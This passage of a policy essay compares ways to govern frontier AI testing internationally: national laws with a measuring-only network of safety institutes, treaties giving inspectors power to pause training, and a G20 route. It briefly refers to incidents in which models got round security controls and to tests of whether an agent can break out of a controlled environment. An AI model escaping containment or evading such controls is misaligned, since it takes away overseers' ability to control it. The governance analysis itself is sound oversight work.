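LeCun's diagnosis also doesn't settle whether outsiders should check the engineering. Bridge collapses and lost aircraft doors are nearly always engineering failures, which is why governments inspect bridges and aircraft. If he is right, the scientists' containment standards look more attractive than capability thresholds. Without a theory of how dangerous the model is, an inspector can still check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether somebody watches the alarms at night and whether staff can disconnect an agent.

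Britain's own institute, a public body with expert staff and no commercial stake in the model, made much the same mistake as the companies, so public control doesn't guarantee safe testing. But the institute reported its incident within a week, which suggests that independence from commercial pressure may at least make disclosure easier. One case can't prove this, and Anthropic reported its own incident about as quickly after finding it.

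### National laws with a network that only measures

A compromise would leave binding rules to national law and limit the Network to technical work. OpenAI's requests come close to this. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cyber-security and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). One rule would require written notice when a model gets round security controls, the kind of problem OpenAI had just had, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out.

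OpenAI's June plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), called for the American institute to conduct mandatory evaluations and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The same passage says it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to release. Under this plan, developers would have to submit to evaluation but would not have to act on the result.

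The Paris signatories wrote a form of the compromise into their declaration, committing to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The commitment supports regulators in countries that have such standards, but it currently adds very little in Britain, where no law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing.

A fuller version might work as follows:

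1. The Network's members agree on a method, for example for testing whether an agent can break out of a controlled environment.
2. Each country's legislature requires developers that sell frontier models there to allow a recognised institute to run the test and to keep the records.
3. One institute tests each model and sends the result to the regulators in the other countries.
4. Each regulator decides under its own law whether to allow the release, demand repairs or impose a penalty.

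Sharing the result saves a great deal of time. If ten institutes each needed three weeks and tested one after another, a developer would wait 30 weeks. The institutes could test at the same time, but few people in the world can do this work, and ten teams would be repeating the same tests.

It matters who chooses the tester. Suppose that each institute has a 20 per cent chance of passing a model that it ought to fail, and that their mistakes are independent. If the Network assigns one tester, the dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If the developer may go to all ten and present whichever result it likes, the chance of at least one pass is

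$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

If the Network assigns two testers and the model has to pass both, the chance falls to $0.2^2$, or 4 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because institutes that use the same method tend to miss the same things. The Network should therefore assign testers, record every attempt, and give the second institute some freedom to test in its own way. These new rules would be modest, but the Network would need something like a secretariat to run them.

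The compromise also keeps the Network's advice separate from punishment. Its members could disagree about a result without deciding whether a company is punished, and the United States could take part without accepting an international authority over its developers. China could adopt the same method under its own law without joining the Network.

The compromise leaves two serious gaps. First, only American law can reliably govern what American companies do before they sell anything, such as training a model or running agents inside the company. Other countries can make access a condition of sale, but a developer might withhold a model from their markets or use it internally for months first. Second, the US government could stop American developers from sending models to a foreign institute, as it apparently did in September 2026. The compromise would work far better if American law guaranteed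 access for partner institutes, but Congress has passed no such law.

### Treaties that would make the institutes inspectors

Some academics would go further and give the institutes powers by treaty. In a 2025 review comparing proposals for international agreements, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to pass audits of the model, its protection against theft and the company's management. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

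A company planning a training run above the threshold would notify the network before starting. Inspectors would examine the company's security and plans, then test partly trained versions of the model at agreed stages. If a version showed a dangerous skill that the company could not control, the inspectors could order the company to stop training until it had better safeguards. The treaty would oblige the company's government to enforce the order.

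This would solve the problem of access but create several others. For example, engineers may be less frank with an inspector who can stop their project. American aviation deals with this by having NASA collect confidential reports while a different agency punishes offenders. A treaty could similarly keep some institutes as advisers and make others inspectors.

The power to pause would also be difficult to share. The Network currently works by consensus, and if that continued, the American institute could block a pause at an American company. If the treaty excluded a developer's home country from the vote, the United States would have even less reason to ratify it. Inspectors from many countries would see valuable secrets. They could work on the developer's premises and take nothing away, as METR's reviewers largely did at OpenAI, but this would require time and a good deal of trust.

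Members would have to revise a fixed computing threshold often, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. They would also need to detect undeclared training runs. Large runs use thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a hidden computer program. But inspectors would have to distinguish a secret training run from ordinary use of the same chips, without help from a government that wanted to hide it.

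Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different treaty in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's regulator enforces the agreed standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods produced using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The safety institutes could supply experts for the reviews without ordering companies to do anything.

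This resembles FATF, where a bad review hurts a country through other countries' decisions. It avoids sending foreign inspectors into developers' offices and gives countries a commercial reason to join. Its weakness is that the threatened penalty is too large to be credible. If the United States stayed outside, certified countries would have to ban American goods made with American AI, which by now could include a large part of US exports. Few governments would do that, and the US government would know it. A milder treaty might restrict only the most capable models and the chips to run them.

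### Guterres's year and Burnham's G20

Nobody is yet negotiating a treaty of either kind. Guterres, who had welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, asked at the Bridgetown summit for a common framework within a year. A year is enough for governments to agree on a list of incident categories or an emergency contact point, but probably not on who may inspect a frontier developer.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's presidency of the G20 in 2027, Stanciuc reported. The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed in September and November because it includes all six powers missing from the first call, among them the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations create no legal duties, so its members are more likely to approve a standard for national laws than to create an inspectorate.

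Britain has begun to prepare with Norway, one of the call's sponsors. Three days after both countries signed in Paris, they issued a statement on AI security and international governance, published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Singapore is working on the technical side. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that practical work must support international cooperation and welcomed OpenAI's mention of the Singaporean institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

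The G20 could ask the Network to draft one standard that its members then put into national law, much as G20 leaders endorsed the Basel Committee's banking rules after the financial crisis. Containment and incident reporting would be sensible first subjects, since inspectors can check both and even a government that dislikes regulation has an interest in keeping foreign AI agents out of its computers. The Network would have to expand its work, because its founding text doesn't cover incidents, nor its 2026 guidance agents.
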